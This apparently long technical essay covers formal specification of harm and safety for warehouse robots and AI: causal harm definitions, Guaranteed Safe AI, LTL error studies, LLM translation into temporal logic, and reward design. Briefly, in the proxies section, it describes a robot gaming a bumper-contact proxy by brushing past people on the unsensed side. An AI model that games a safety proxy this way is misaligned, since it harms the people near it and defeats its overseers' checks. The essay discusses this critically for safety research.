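The figure of 0.1 depends on the assumption that robustness and allergy are independent. If every allergic patient were robust, the expected harm would be 0.2, and if none were, it would be 0. A trial would show the same survival rates in all three cases.

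### When a utility function becomes harmful

Richens and colleagues call an action strictly harmful if another action has at least as high an expected utility and a lower expected harm. They call an objective strictly harmful if at least one policy that maximises it sometimes takes such an action. They prove that the user's own utility function can become strictly harmful when outcome probabilities change.

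The theorem requires the utility to be "outcome dependent" for the default action and at least one other. This means that the best outcome under either action is better for the user than the worst outcome under the other, so neither action is guaranteed to turn out better. The theorem also assumes a single decision and no hidden common causes. Under these conditions, some shift in the outcome probabilities makes maximising the utility strictly harmful, though not every shift necessarily does.

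This result is limited, because an agent that maximises expected utility never passes over an action that has more of it, and so can take a strictly harmful action only when two actions tie, as the two treatments do. Breaking ties in favour of less harm would solve the problem, but the agent would need the causal model to do it.

A companion theorem covers every objective that scores only actions, contexts and outcomes, including objectives learned from human feedback. It requires outcome dependence for the default action and two others, and the harm it describes can occur without a tie. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, an agent whose objective penalises variable results normally chooses lower and less harmful doses. But if untreated patients' results start to vary widely and higher doses reduce the variation, the agent chooses doses that are more harmful, and less effective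 on average, than the dose with the best average effect.

The proposed remedy is to maximise U − λh, where λ > 0 sets the weight on harm. This objective is never strictly harmful under any shift, but computing it requires a correct causal model of the new circumstances. In the aripiprazole model, setting λ to 100 lowers the best dose from 19.3 to 17.3 mg a day. Lower doses can cut expected harm by 90% while giving up only 2% of the average improvement.

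### A default utility instead of a default action

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, do without a default action. By their definition, an action harms someone if two conditions hold:

- the outcome's utility is below a default utility d
- for some alternative action, taking the actual action instead caused this outcome instead of a better one

Their test for causation also changes the action and recomputes the outcome, but it may hold other variables at their actual values. This helps when a second cause would have produced the same outcome. If Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits him, he would have died even without the heart attack. The test still identifies the heart attack as the cause by holding fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him.

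The same method changes the verdict on Ana. If we hold fixed the fact that the rack did not kill her and remove the push, she is unhurt. If d is the utility of being unhurt, the push harmed her. But it did not "strictly" harm her, because strict harm also requires that the alternative would not actually have turned out worse, and staying still would have killed her. If the engineers add a gentler push to the list of possible actions, the push that broke her arm becomes strictly harmful. Beckers and colleagues reason this way about a self-driving car that injures its passenger by steering into a fence to avoid a worse crash.

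Richens and colleagues use another case to argue that this definition implies harm where there is none. A soldier is drowning, and his officer could swim out to save him. One enemy sharpshooter will fire if the officer tries, and another will fire if he doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies. Under the formula for h, the officer did no harm, since the soldier would have died either way. Under the causal definition, we can hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire. The soldier then survives the attempted rescue, so the officer harmed him by staying.

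Beckers and colleagues give their own counterexample, in which a doctor follows the guidelines in prescribing a drug and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. If following the guidelines is the default action, h is zero, although the doctor plainly harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues reply that anyone asking whether the drug itself did harm should choose no treatment as the default. That gives the expected answer, but choosing this default requires already knowing which comparison to make. The default utility raises similar questions. Beckers and colleagues suggest that a diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters count on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one.

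### Adding history and a causal model to the state

An engineer could enlarge the state to include the robot's latest action, the collapse of the rack and a causal model. A program could then compute h, and the labelling function could make *harm* true whenever h exceeded a threshold. Ana and Ben would get different labels, and *harm* would formally be a proposition like any other. The engineer would still have to choose the default action, the utility function and the threshold, and defend a causal model that data alone cannot confirm.

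Even the causal equations and the history together may not be enough to label harm. Richens and colleagues discuss two stories with the same causal equations. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2 from him. In the other, Alice shoots Bob dead, which prevents Eve from torturing him to death. Intuitively, Alice harmed Bob by the theft but not by the shot. To get both verdicts, Richens and colleagues hold Eve's behaviour fixed for the theft and let it vary for the shot. No labelling function can return both verdicts from the equations and the history alone, so somebody also has to specify which causal paths count. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeller too much freedom to tailor the result.

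The formula for h covers a single decision, so applying it to a long run also requires choosing when the default action begins. Suppose the default action is to stay still, and the robot parked across a fire exit an hour ago. Remaining there is harmless compared with staying still from now on, but may be harmful compared with having stayed still since the start of the shift.

### Putting the comparison into the formula

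Engineers could instead keep the labels simple and express the comparison in the logic. Finkbeiner and Siber (2023), in *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics*, add counterfactual operators to QPTL, an extension of LTL. One of these, written here as φ □→ ψ, means roughly that ψ is true in all the traces that satisfy φ and otherwise differ as little as possible from the actual one. A formula for harm by pushing could be

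F broken_arm ∧ (G ¬push □→ G ¬(broken_arm ∨ killed)).

It requires that the worker's arm breaks and that the worker would have stayed alive and unhurt if the robot had never pushed. The propositions *push*, *broken_arm* and *killed* are ordinary labels.

To evaluate the formula, someone has to supply a set of possible traces and a relation that determines which are closer to the actual one. Finkbeiner and Siber give an example of such a relation, which tracks a chosen set of propositions and counts one trace as closer than another if its changes to those propositions are a subset of the other's. Suppose Ana and Ben each stand under a rack. In every possible trace, a push breaks the worker's arm and moves the worker clear, a falling rack kills anyone still under it, and nothing else can hurt them.

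If the relation tracks *push* and *rack_falls*, the formula is true for Ben and false for Ana, as intended. If it tracks only *push*, traces in which a rack falls on Ben are as close to the actual trace as those in which the rack stays up. Ben then dies in some of the closest traces, so the formula is false and the needless push counts as harmless.

Finkbeiner and Siber prove that a computer can decide whether such a formula holds on a trace that eventually repeats, provided that QPTL can express both the set of possible traces and the similarity relation. The worst-case running time grows extremely fast, and they suggest that simpler fragments may be more practical. Their grammar also doesn't allow counterfactuals inside temporal operators, so the formula above can't replace *harm* in G ¬harm. It applies to a run as a whole. *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (2025) introduces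 another temporal logic, YLTL, in which each counterfactual operator refers to a particular agent's similarity relation.

People still have to make these choices, but putting them in the formula makes some of them easier to see, as with the 30-second limit for crash reports. The default action appears as G ¬push, and a crude utility function appears as the list of outcomes the worker would have avoided.

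### Measurable proxies

The company could also restrict things it can measure, such as contact or injuries, instead of harm itself. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) warns that a proxy may track harm well in normal situations but stop doing so once a system optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. For example, a robot trained to reduce the number of contacts its bumper records could learn to brush past people on the side that has no switch.

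A proxy also has an implicit default action and utility function. The rule G ¬touches_person treats keeping away from people as the default and forbids any touch, even one that would save a life. This may be reasonable in a warehouse, where robots rarely get the chance to rescue anyone. In medicine, a ban on deaths caused by treatment would rule out a risky treatment even if it were the only one available and raised survival from 50% to 80%.

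### Specifications for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want powerful AI systems to come with quantitative safety guarantees. Their proposal has three parts: a world model that predicts the effects of the AI's actions, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification in the model, or bounds the probability that it does. They rank specifications from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, which encodes everything humans might want in every context. Level 3 consists of hand-written rules for limited properties, such as avoiding collisions. Level 4 combines a top-level logical formula with neural networks that link human concepts to physical states, so the networks are in effect a learned labelling function.

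The paper describes several ways to obtain a specification. People could write it by hand, learn it from data, or choose deliberately conservative conditions. AI systems could suggest specifications and find cases where two candidates give different results. Ideally, society would decide which risks are acceptable through collective deliberation. Specifications may include counterfactual queries, and the paper cites the work of Beckers and colleagues as a possible way to define harm. It also acknowledges that "harm" is vague and that even unlimited data may not reveal which reward function people have.

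One of their examples is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Checking this would take a very detailed world model, because the effects of advice depend on so many facts. The alternative is to forbid advice that the chatbot itself believes to be harmful, but then someone has to find out what it believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that an AI's behaviour gives only a range for how harmful the AI believes a decision to be, relative to a chosen baseline, even if the AI correctly predicts the effects of each decision. An AI that knew all the survival rates in the treatment example could still put the expected harm of the risky treatment anywhere from 0 to 0.2.

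Critics doubt that anyone can write good enough specifications. Andrew Dickson argues that people should not expect strong guarantees that drones will never harm anyone, let alone guarantees against more complex threats. Tom Dietterich argues that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because that would require perfect knowledge of one's own uncertainty. Agustin Martinez Suñe replied to Dickson that a specification may allow some probability of harmful outcomes, so the approach does not require a zero failure rate. This answers the objection about certainty, but bounding the probability of harm still requires a definition of harm.

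Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that specifications will often just mark which states a system may enter in a particular setting. She says engineers may also need to prove only that the AI stays within reach of states from which a simpler backup controller can recover. She adds that other approaches also struggle to capture what people intend, and that outsiders can at least inspect an explicit specification.

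These answers mostly use conservative proxies instead of defining harm. Ammann's example from biology is a rule against making any virus whose proteins could help it enter human cells. This rule would also block some useful gene therapies. Ammann considers the approach promising for power grids and supply chains but not for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* includes AI systems that could exploit human psychology among those the approach is meant to contain. A commenter asked how anyone would write a specification that rules out such exploitation. A list of forbidden states would not be enough if the same decision can result from either honest advice or manipulation.

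## Writing the formula and checking what it means

Even when every definition is settled and every label is correct, the warehouse's engineers can write a formula that means something other than the rule they intended.

### From an English rule to a formula

Take a version of the alarm rule with two kinds of alarm: "After fire alarms and intruder alarms, the robot must stay out of the zone until the supervisor gives the all-clear." The propositions are *fire*, *intruder*, *zone* and *cleared*. An engineer might build the formula from the inside out:

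1. "Stay out of the zone" becomes ¬zone.
2. "Until the all-clear" turns this into ¬zone W cleared. The operator is W because the all-clear may never come.
3. The alarms start the duty. Either one is enough, so the English "and" becomes ∨, which gives (fire ∨ intruder) → (¬zone W cleared).
4. The rule covers every alarm during the run, so the whole expression goes inside G: G((fire ∨ intruder) → (¬zone W cleared)).

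The English sentence leaves much of this to the engineer. It does not cover the case where the all-clear never comes, its "and" means "or", and it has no word for "always". It is also unclear whether "after" includes the step at which the alarm goes off. The formula includes that step, as the original alarm rule does. Writing X(¬zone W cleared) after the arrow would give a robot inside the zone one step to leave, but an all-clear at the same step as the alarm would no longer count.

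The next table shows three typical mistakes, each with a short trace on which the engineer's formula and the intended rule give different results. Every trace continues forever with empty label sets.

| Mistake | Engineer's formula | Trace | Intended rule | Engineer's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| strong until instead of weak | G((fire ∨ intruder) → (¬zone U cleared)) | {fire}, {}, … | satisfied | violated |
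| missing "always" | (fire ∨ intruder) → (¬zone W cleared) | {}, {fire}, {zone}, {}, … | violated | satisfied |
| condition that never occurs | G((fire ∧ intruder) → (¬zone W cleared)) | {fire}, {zone}, {}, … | violated | satisfied |

The first mistake makes the rule too strict, so if the engineers evaluate the formula at the end of each shift, robots that did nothing wrong will fail, and someone will probably notice. The other two make the rule too lenient. Without G, the formula covers only an alarm at step 0, and with ∧ it covers only the case where two alarms occur at the same step. A controller can pass every test against either formula while ignoring ordinary alarms, so nobody has a reason to look for the mistake.

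### How often people get LTL wrong

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied such mistakes over two years. Two of them had attended a talk on robot planning where the speaker made an error while introducing LTL and nobody in the audience noticed. In the first round, 90 students in a logic course wrote questions and answered each other's, which helped the team find revealing ones. In later rounds, the team put the best questions to 57 more students, 29 researchers who had seen LTL before, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. Most questions were about very simple systems, such as a panel with a red, a green and a blue light.

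| Share of wrong answers | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| English into formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Writing formulas was harder than reading them in every group. The most common writing error was a missing G, which occurred in at least one answer to every question. Participants confused strong and weak until mainly when reading. About half of the 57 students, and 9 of the 11 who thought aloud, read U as if its second part did not have to happen. A reviewer who reads U this way would approve the first formula in the table of mistakes.

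In another error, two formal-methods researchers and 15 students translated "The red light is on in exactly one state" as something like F(red ∧ X G ¬red). This formula is true whenever there is a last state in which the light is on, so the light may also have been on earlier. A correct version is ¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red), which also requires the light to be off in every earlier state.

Even specialists in these errors can make mistakes. Greenman and colleagues list (G red) U ¬red as a common wrong answer and describe it as unsatisfiable, but it is true whenever the light is off at the first step. In that case, the definition of U does not require G red to hold at any step.

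The error rates do not translate directly into rates of faulty specifications. The students all came from one university and had the same instructor, and participants had no tools to test their formulas. Ambiguous English also caused some of the errors. In the round with 57 students, 18 of the 285 formulas were correct for a different but reasonable reading, such as taking "will turn on" to mean that the light must first be off. On the other hand, real specifications are longer than these questions, and some participants answered correctly despite a misunderstanding. For example, some added F y to x U y, which already guarantees F y.

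### Thresholds, time bounds and robustness

Signal temporal logic (STL) formulas include numerical thresholds and time bounds. Their basic statements, called predicates, have the form f(s) > c, where f computes a number from the state s and c is the threshold. The time bounds are attached to the operators, so G_[a,b] φ requires φ to hold at every step from a to b steps from now, and F_[a,b] φ requires φ to hold in at least one of those steps.

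STL also gives each run a robustness score ρ, which is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if the run violates it. The size of the score measures the margin:

- for a predicate f(s) > c at step t, ρ is f(s_t) − c
- for ¬φ, ρ is minus the score of φ
- for φ ∧ ψ, ρ is the smaller of the two scores
- for G_[a,b] φ, ρ is the smallest score of φ in the window
- for F_[a,b] φ, ρ is the largest score of φ in the window

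Suppose a robot must keep more than 0.5 m from the nearest person during steps 0 to 4, and must slow to below 0.3 m/s at some point in that time. With d for distance and v for speed, the formula is G_[0,4](d > 0.5) ∧ F_[0,4](v < 0.3).

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| distance d (m) | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| margin d − 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| speed v (m/s) | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
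| margin 0.3 − v | −0.9 | −0.6 | −0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

The smallest distance margin is 0.3 and the largest speed margin is 0.1, so the score is min(0.3, 0.1) = 0.1. The robot narrowly satisfies the rule, and its speed determines the score. If the engineers measured speed in km/h instead, the speed margin would be 0.36, the score would rise to 0.3, and distance would determine it. The robot would still satisfy the rule, because changing the units affects only the score. Anyone who compares controllers by robustness therefore has to decide how many metres of distance should count as much as one metre per second of speed.

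A margin of 0.1 may also be smaller than the sensor's error. *Differentiable Ternary Temporal Logic Semantics with Polynomial Surrogate Networks* (Matheu, Damera and colleagues, 2026) adds a third truth value, Unknown, for margins strictly between −δ and δ, where δ is chosen by the user. With δ = 0.2, the distance requirement in the example is still true, but the speed requirement becomes Unknown, and so does the whole rule. The paper also uses Unknown for unfinished runs. After step 2, the robot has not yet slowed down but still can, so the verdict is Unknown. If the robot had already come within 0.3 m of someone, giving a margin of −0.2, the verdict would be false immediately.

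### Asking people whether a specification is safe

Researchers often say temporal-logic specifications are easy for people to interpret. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim, none of which had tested it on anyone but the authors. They then tested the claim on 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods.

Participants saw a grid with a game of capture the flag and an STL specification that restricted the blue team's plans. To win, blue had to bring the flag home while avoiding the red players, who never moved. For each case, participants chose one of three answers: every plan that satisfies the specification wins, no plan can satisfy it, or some plan satisfies it and still loses. Each participant judged 30 of 60 cases, and the specifications appeared as formulas, indented English text or decision trees.

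On average, participants got 45% of the cases right, with a standard deviation of 20%. Half of the specifications were valid, so a participant who approved everything would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards approving, so they were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were about equally confident when right and when wrong. Participants preferred the English text, but it did not significantly improve their scores.

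Participants had to understand the formula and also consider every plan that the specification allowed, which a computer does much better. Since translating the symbols into English did not help, the symbols were probably not the main obstacle. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. The participants were new to the game, had little at stake and no practice in checking specifications, so the researchers do not apply the 45% to real robots.

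The tendency to approve is more worrying than the average, because a safety reviewer with this bias will miss the specifications that most need fixing. Siu and colleagues saw signs of the same bias when they reanalysed the answers that Greenman's participants gave about individual traces.

### Moving arithmetic into the formula

STL can express thresholds, but some conditions also involve object codes, database entries or relations between several variables. Olivieri and colleagues use first-order logic for the pickup conditions of their warehouse robot. Their method replaces each condition with a new proposition and builds an automaton from the resulting formula. At every step, a solver determines which of these propositions are true, so the researchers call the solver an "extremely general labeling function".

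One of their tasks is for a car to reach point A and then point B while staying inside a strip:

The formula G(x_min ≤ x ≤ x_max) ∧ F((x − x_a)² + (y − y_a)² < r_a² ∧ F((x − x_b)² + (y − y_b)² < r_b²)) combines a safety requirement with a sequence of two goals. The G term requires x to stay between x_min and x_max at all times. The nested F terms require the system to be inside the circle of radius r_a around (x_a, y_a) at some moment, and inside the circle of radius r_b around (x_b, y_b) at that moment or later.

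An engineer can set a new task by changing the constants, without writing any labelling code. The temporal part still needs care, because the formula is also true if the car goes to B, then to A and back to B, which may not be what the engineer meant by "A first, then B".

In the full logic, a formula can compare a variable with its own value at the next step, but no algorithm can decide for every such formula whether some trace satisfies it. Olivieri and colleagues therefore leave out these comparisons. Without them, engineers cannot write "speed may rise by at most 0.5 m/s per step" unless they add the previous speed to the state.

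Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, use a similar logic to build shields, which block unsafe actions. In their running example, the environment picks an integer x at each step and the controller answers with an integer y. Two rules always apply:

- if x < 10, then y > 9 at the next step
- if x ≥ 10, then y ≤ x at the same step

If x is 5 and then 10, the only legal answer at the second step is y = 10. Software that treated "x < 10", "y > 9" and "y ≤ x" as three unrelated propositions could miss the connections between them. It would even allow all three to be true at once, which is impossible for integers. Rodríguez and colleagues therefore generate an additional formula that excludes impossible combinations.

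With any of these logics, engineers still have to choose f and c and measure the state. In the robustness example, the robot meets the distance requirement if the threshold is 0.5 m but not if it is 0.9 m, and the result may also depend on whether engineers measure d from the robot's base or from the tips of its forks. A solver will evaluate any of these versions correctly, but its output does not show which one the engineers need.

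### Automatic checks

An easy way to test a formula is to run it on a few short traces whose correct verdict everyone agrees on, including some that should fail. The traces in the table of mistakes would have revealed all three errors. But the engineers have to think of the right traces, and someone who overlooks the case where no all-clear comes will not test it.

A vacuity test detects implications that hold only because their condition never occurs. To test G(p → q) on a set of runs, the engineers replace q with "false". If G(p → false) also holds on every run, p never happened, and the runs contain no evidence about whether q holds when p does. This test would catch the formula with fire ∧ intruder. It would also flag a correct formula if nobody had set off an alarm during testing, or if the robot's microphone never picked one up. The engineers then have to find out whether the problem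 is in the formula, the choice of runs or the labels.

Software can also check that at least one trace satisfies the formula and at least one violates it. But as Greenman and colleagues point out, a formula can pass such checks and still be wrong because its author misunderstood the logic. Comparing the formula with the controller may not reveal the mistake either, because the controller may contain the same one.

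### Translation by language models

Language models can now draft formulas from English. The most systematic recent test is by Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*. They generated 1,475 formulas, most of them at random, turned each into English by fixed rules, and had three models paraphrase the results, which gave 5,900 sentences in all. A translation back into a formula counted as correct only if it was satisfied by exactly the same traces as the original.

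With a few examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 translated 69% of the sentences correctly and GPT-5.5 translated 67%. Accuracy fell as the formulas became longer and more deeply nested. On 42 requirements from an older benchmark with simpler formulas, the two models translated 76% and 74% correctly. Newer models may do better.

Random formulas are often stranger than anything an engineer would write, so these scores may understate how well the models handle ordinary rules. Some of the failures also came from bad English. The researchers reviewed the paraphrases that no model had translated correctly and rewrote 29.3% of all paraphrases, which raised average success by 9 to 11 percentage points. Another benchmark, used in *LTLGuard* (2026), contains a requirement that nobody could understand, even with the reference formula: "a must always hold, but if is exceeds, it allow two timestamps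 to recover".

Bayat and colleagues used placeholders such as "prop3" for the propositions, so the models did not have to work out which facts a sentence was about. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) tests translation in context, which may be harder. Of its own system's outputs, 93.7% were well-formed formulas, but only 27.8% had the right meaning. Since 86.2% were well-formed and also passed checks that at least one trace satisfies the formula and at least one violates it, at least 58% of the outputs passed every automatic check but had the wrong meaning.

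Timing words cause some of these errors. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), the older model GPT-4o translated 49 of 112 aerospace requirements correctly. One of its wrong formulas required an output to change in the same step that the system entered a mode, which the original requirement did not demand. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found no study with a semantic error rate below 10% on open-ended tasks. It warns that checking a plan against a wrong formula can make an unsafe plan look safe.

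A sentence may also have more than one correct translation, so Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, judged formulas by hand instead of comparing them with a single answer. They had six models translate each of 15 requirements from real software documents five times, which gave 450 formulas, and concluded that the models are becoming useful for drafting. They also describe tools that help people check a draft. In nl2spec, the model lists which part of the sentence became which part of the formula, so that the user can correct a single part. Another tool, ltl2timeline, draws the formula as a timeline. FRET accepts only requirements written in a restricted language instead of free English.

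Bayat and colleagues translate the draft formula back into English by fixed rules and ask the user to confirm it before any software builds a controller. This helps with gross errors, but their rules turn x U y into "x holds until y holds", which leaves it unclear whether y has to happen. A user who wanted weak until could easily confirm a formula with strong until. It would be better to ask the user whether the robot breaks the rule if y never happens.

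### Learning the formula from examples

Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, base their method on such questions. Their program keeps a list of all formulas up to a certain size that fit the answers so far. It picks two formulas and a trace that satisfies only one of them, then asks the user whether the behaviour in that trace is acceptable. The answer eliminates at least one formula, and the program continues until no remaining formula differs from its current guess.

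In one example, every pickup must lead to a delivery, with no other pickup in between:

G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)).

At one point the program's candidate formula is G(pickup → F X deliver), which requires only that some delivery follow each pickup. It shows the user the trace {pickup}, {pickup}, {deliver}. The user rejects this trace because the robot picked up a second object before delivering the first, and this rules out the candidate. The program finds the right formula after 16 labelled traces, or after 20 without the user's initial hint that a delivery should follow each pickup.

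Roy and Huang tested the program on 36 formulas. When it could compare its guess with every remaining candidate, it identified all of them, apart from differences that could never matter in the given environment. It needed about 16 labelled traces on average when any trace was possible and about 12 in simulated environments. Hints from the user cut the number of questions by up to 16%. But when the program used a wrong hint to discard candidates, it found the right formula in only 54–74% of runs.

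So far, the program has been tested only with a simulated user that never mislabels a trace. A person would sometimes make mistakes, and one wrong label would remove the correct formula from the list. Formula size is another limit. The largest formula in the tests had seven parts, counting operators and basic statements. The original alarm rule needs nine because the program has no weak until, so the rule would have to be written as (¬zone U cleared) ∨ G ¬zone. A single run for formulas of up to nine parts generated 31 million candidates and used 3.4 GB of memory.

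The method also depends on the user knowing what the labels mean. If the query is {alarm}, {zone}, {cleared}, the supervisor may picture a robot driving through the zone, while the labelling function also makes *zone* true when the robot's forks stick out over the line. The program could then learn a formula that is right for the labels as the supervisor understands them but wrong for the labelling function in use.

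### What plain LTL cannot express

People sometimes think LTL cannot express things that it can. In the study by Greenman and colleagues, students said seven times that a sentence was impossible to write in LTL, and they were wrong each time. LTL does have limits, most of which arise because a formula is true or false of one trace at a time.

One consequence is that a formula cannot contain a probability. The earlier statement that a robot obeys a rule with probability 0.999 was about the formula, and was not part of it. Probabilistic temporal logics remove this restriction. *SENTIL* (2026) gives an example for an insulin pump:

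P_<0.001(F_[0,86400](g < 60)).

Here g is the patient's blood glucose and 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day, so the formula requires the probability of a dangerous low on a given day to be below 0.001. Checking this takes many runs, and *SENTIL* used 1,000 simulated ones. Even if glucose had stayed high enough in all of them, counting alone would show only that the probability is below about 0.003, with 95% confidence.

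LTL also cannot express that something remains possible. An engineer can use it to require that the robot eventually reach an exit, but not that the robot always be able to reach one, because the second requirement is about runs that may never happen. Computation tree logic (CTL) can express it, because CTL has operators for what happens in some or all possible futures.

Finally, LTL cannot compare runs. The counterfactual operators described earlier make one kind of comparison, between the actual run and similar ones. Fairness and privacy rules often need comparisons too. Suppose the warehouse requires its robot to give agency workers as much room as permanent staff. If the robot passes a permanent worker at 1.2 m in one run and an agency worker at 0.6 m in another, each run satisfies a 0.5 m minimum, and the difference shows only when the two runs are compared.

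## Training a controller to satisfy a formula

Suppose the warehouse's engineers have settled their definitions, written the alarm rule correctly and given the robot labels that are always right. They still have to train a controller to obey the rule. Software first translates the rule's formula into an automaton. The engineers then pair the automaton's state with the state of the world, define a reward that depends on the pair, and run an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm.

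### Pairing the world with the monitor

Reinforcement learning normally assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to choosing an action. The alarm rule breaks this assumption. Whether a robot in a loading bay beside the zone may enter depends on whether an alarm went off a minute ago, but its position and sensor readings can be the same with or without that alarm.

A product MDP restores the assumption by adding the monitor's state q to the world's state s. Its states are pairs (s, q), its actions are those of the original MDP, and its transition probabilities are

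P×((s′, q′) | (s, q), a) = P(s′ | s, a) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise,

where δ is the monitor's transition table. The world moves as before, and the monitor reads the labels of each new state. (In some papers it reads the labels of the state the robot is leaving, which delays the verdict by one step.)

Suppose that at each step an alarm goes off with probability 0.01, the all-clear arrives with probability 0.05, and otherwise there is no signal. A robot in the loading bay can stay there or enter the zone. The monitor from the first section then moves as follows:

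| Monitor state | Action | Next: normal | Next: restricted | Next: violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| normal | stay in the bay | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |
| normal | enter the zone | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 |
| restricted | stay in the bay | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 |
| restricted | enter the zone | 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 |

A policy that receives only the robot's position has to choose actions the same way in the normal and restricted states, whereas a policy for the product MDP can enter in the normal state and wait in the restricted one.

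An alarm that sounds while the robot is in the zone counts as a violation, so the surest way to satisfy the alarm rule is never to enter. A robot trained on this rule alone could stay in the bay forever. The engineers could add G F delivered, which requires deliveries to continue forever. But if every route crosses the zone, each delivery carries some risk, so the probability of obeying both rules forever is zero under every policy, and the combined formula gives careful and reckless robots the same score.

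### Turning acceptance into reward

For formulas about endless behaviour, researchers usually use a Büchi automaton, which accepts a trace if its run on that trace visits accepting states infinitely often. In the monitor for the alarm rule, the normal and restricted states are accepting and the violated state is not. For G F charging, the automaton visits an accepting state each time the robot charges.

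A formula such as F G parked, which requires the robot to eventually park and stay parked forever, is harder because the automaton has to guess when the robot has parked for the last time. A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton represents this guess as a jump. The jump becomes an extra action in the product MDP, and the policy learns when to take it.

The reward must then favour policies whose runs the automaton accepts. Bozkurt and colleagues proposed a scheme for this in 2020, which *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* also uses. Each visit to an accepting state gives a reward of 1 − β and multiplies all later rewards by β. A visit to any other state gives no reward and multiplies later rewards by γ. Both factors are slightly below 1. As γ approaches 1, with β approaching 1 much more slowly, the expected total reward approaches the probability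 of satisfying the formula.

Reward machines let engineers set the rewards themselves. A reward machine has a finite set of states, a starting state, a rule for moving between states when it reads a set of labels, a reward for each move, and a discount factor. One for the warehouse could give a reward of 1 for each delivery and −50 for each violation of the alarm rule, after which it returns to its normal state. A step inside the zone with a 1% risk of an alarm would then reduce the expected reward by 0.5, so a short crossing could be worth making for a delivery. Reward machines suit tasks that finish, such as those written in LTLf, and tasks where engineers want trade-offs of this kind, but someone has to justify the size of the penalty.

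Formula progression, which the first section used to build the monitor, can also replace the automaton during training. The product state is then the world's state together with the remaining formula. If the task is F(pickup ∧ F deliver), a step labelled *pickup* leaves F deliver, and a later step labelled *deliver* leaves "true", which gives the reward. This is most useful when one policy has to handle many formulas, because a neural network can take the remaining formula as input, whereas an automaton's state number has no meaning outside that automaton.

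### When discounting favours the wrong policy

The reward based on β and γ matches the satisfaction probability only in the limit, but training always uses fixed values. A run that never violates the alarm rule earns (1 − β)(1 + β + β² + …) = 1. A run that first violates it at step k should earn 0, but it has already earned 1 − β^k by then.

Suppose policy A always obeys the rule for 500 steps and then breaks it, while policy B breaks it immediately in 2% of runs and never in the others.

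| | Probability of satisfying the rule | Return, β = 0.99 | Return, β = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A, violation at step 500 | 0 | 0.993 | 0.918 |
| Policy B | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

With β = 0.99, the policy that is certain to break the rule has the higher return. Raising β to 0.995 corrects the ranking, but if policy A's violation came at step 1,000, its return would again be 0.993. Values of β closer to 1 shift the problem to later violations and usually slow learning, since rewards from the distant future then matter almost as much as immediate ones.

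*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) describes the several years it took researchers to find rewards that are correct even in the limit. In 2014, Sadigh and colleagues proposed LTL objectives for reinforcement learning that does not first build a model of the environment. They derived rewards from Rabin automata, which also specify states that a run may visit only finitely often. In 2019, Hahn and colleagues found counterexamples showing that this translation was not entirely correct. Hahn's group and, separately, Hasanbeig and colleagues then turned to limit-deterministic Büchi automata, and Hahn's version fixed the problem. In 2020, Bozkurt and colleagues published a scheme that gives rewards more often than these, and Hahn's group published its own denser rewards.

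### Which formulas can come with a guarantee

A better-designed reward cannot remove the underlying difficulty. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, asked when an algorithm can guarantee a good policy after finitely many steps of experience. For any ε and δ, the algorithm must return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose probability of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The amount of experience can depend on ε, δ, the formula and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, because the algorithm does not know them.

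They proved that such an algorithm exists for every finite MDP and every labelling function if and only if the formula is "finitary", meaning that for some number H, the first H steps of any trace determine whether it satisfies the formula. For example, "no collision in the first 1,000 steps" is finitary, with H = 1,000. The rule G ¬collision is not, because a run without a collision so far can always have one later.

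A small example shows the main idea of the proof. A robot stands at a junction and can go left or right. In warehouse 1, going left takes it to a safe dock with probability p, and going right causes a collision with probability p. Otherwise, it stays at the junction. In warehouse 2, the effects of going left and right are swapped. A robot that reaches the dock stays there for ever. The algorithm's input does not specify which warehouse the robot is in.

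1. Always choosing the correct direction satisfies G ¬collision with probability 1. Always choosing the other direction eventually causes a collision with probability 1, however small p is.
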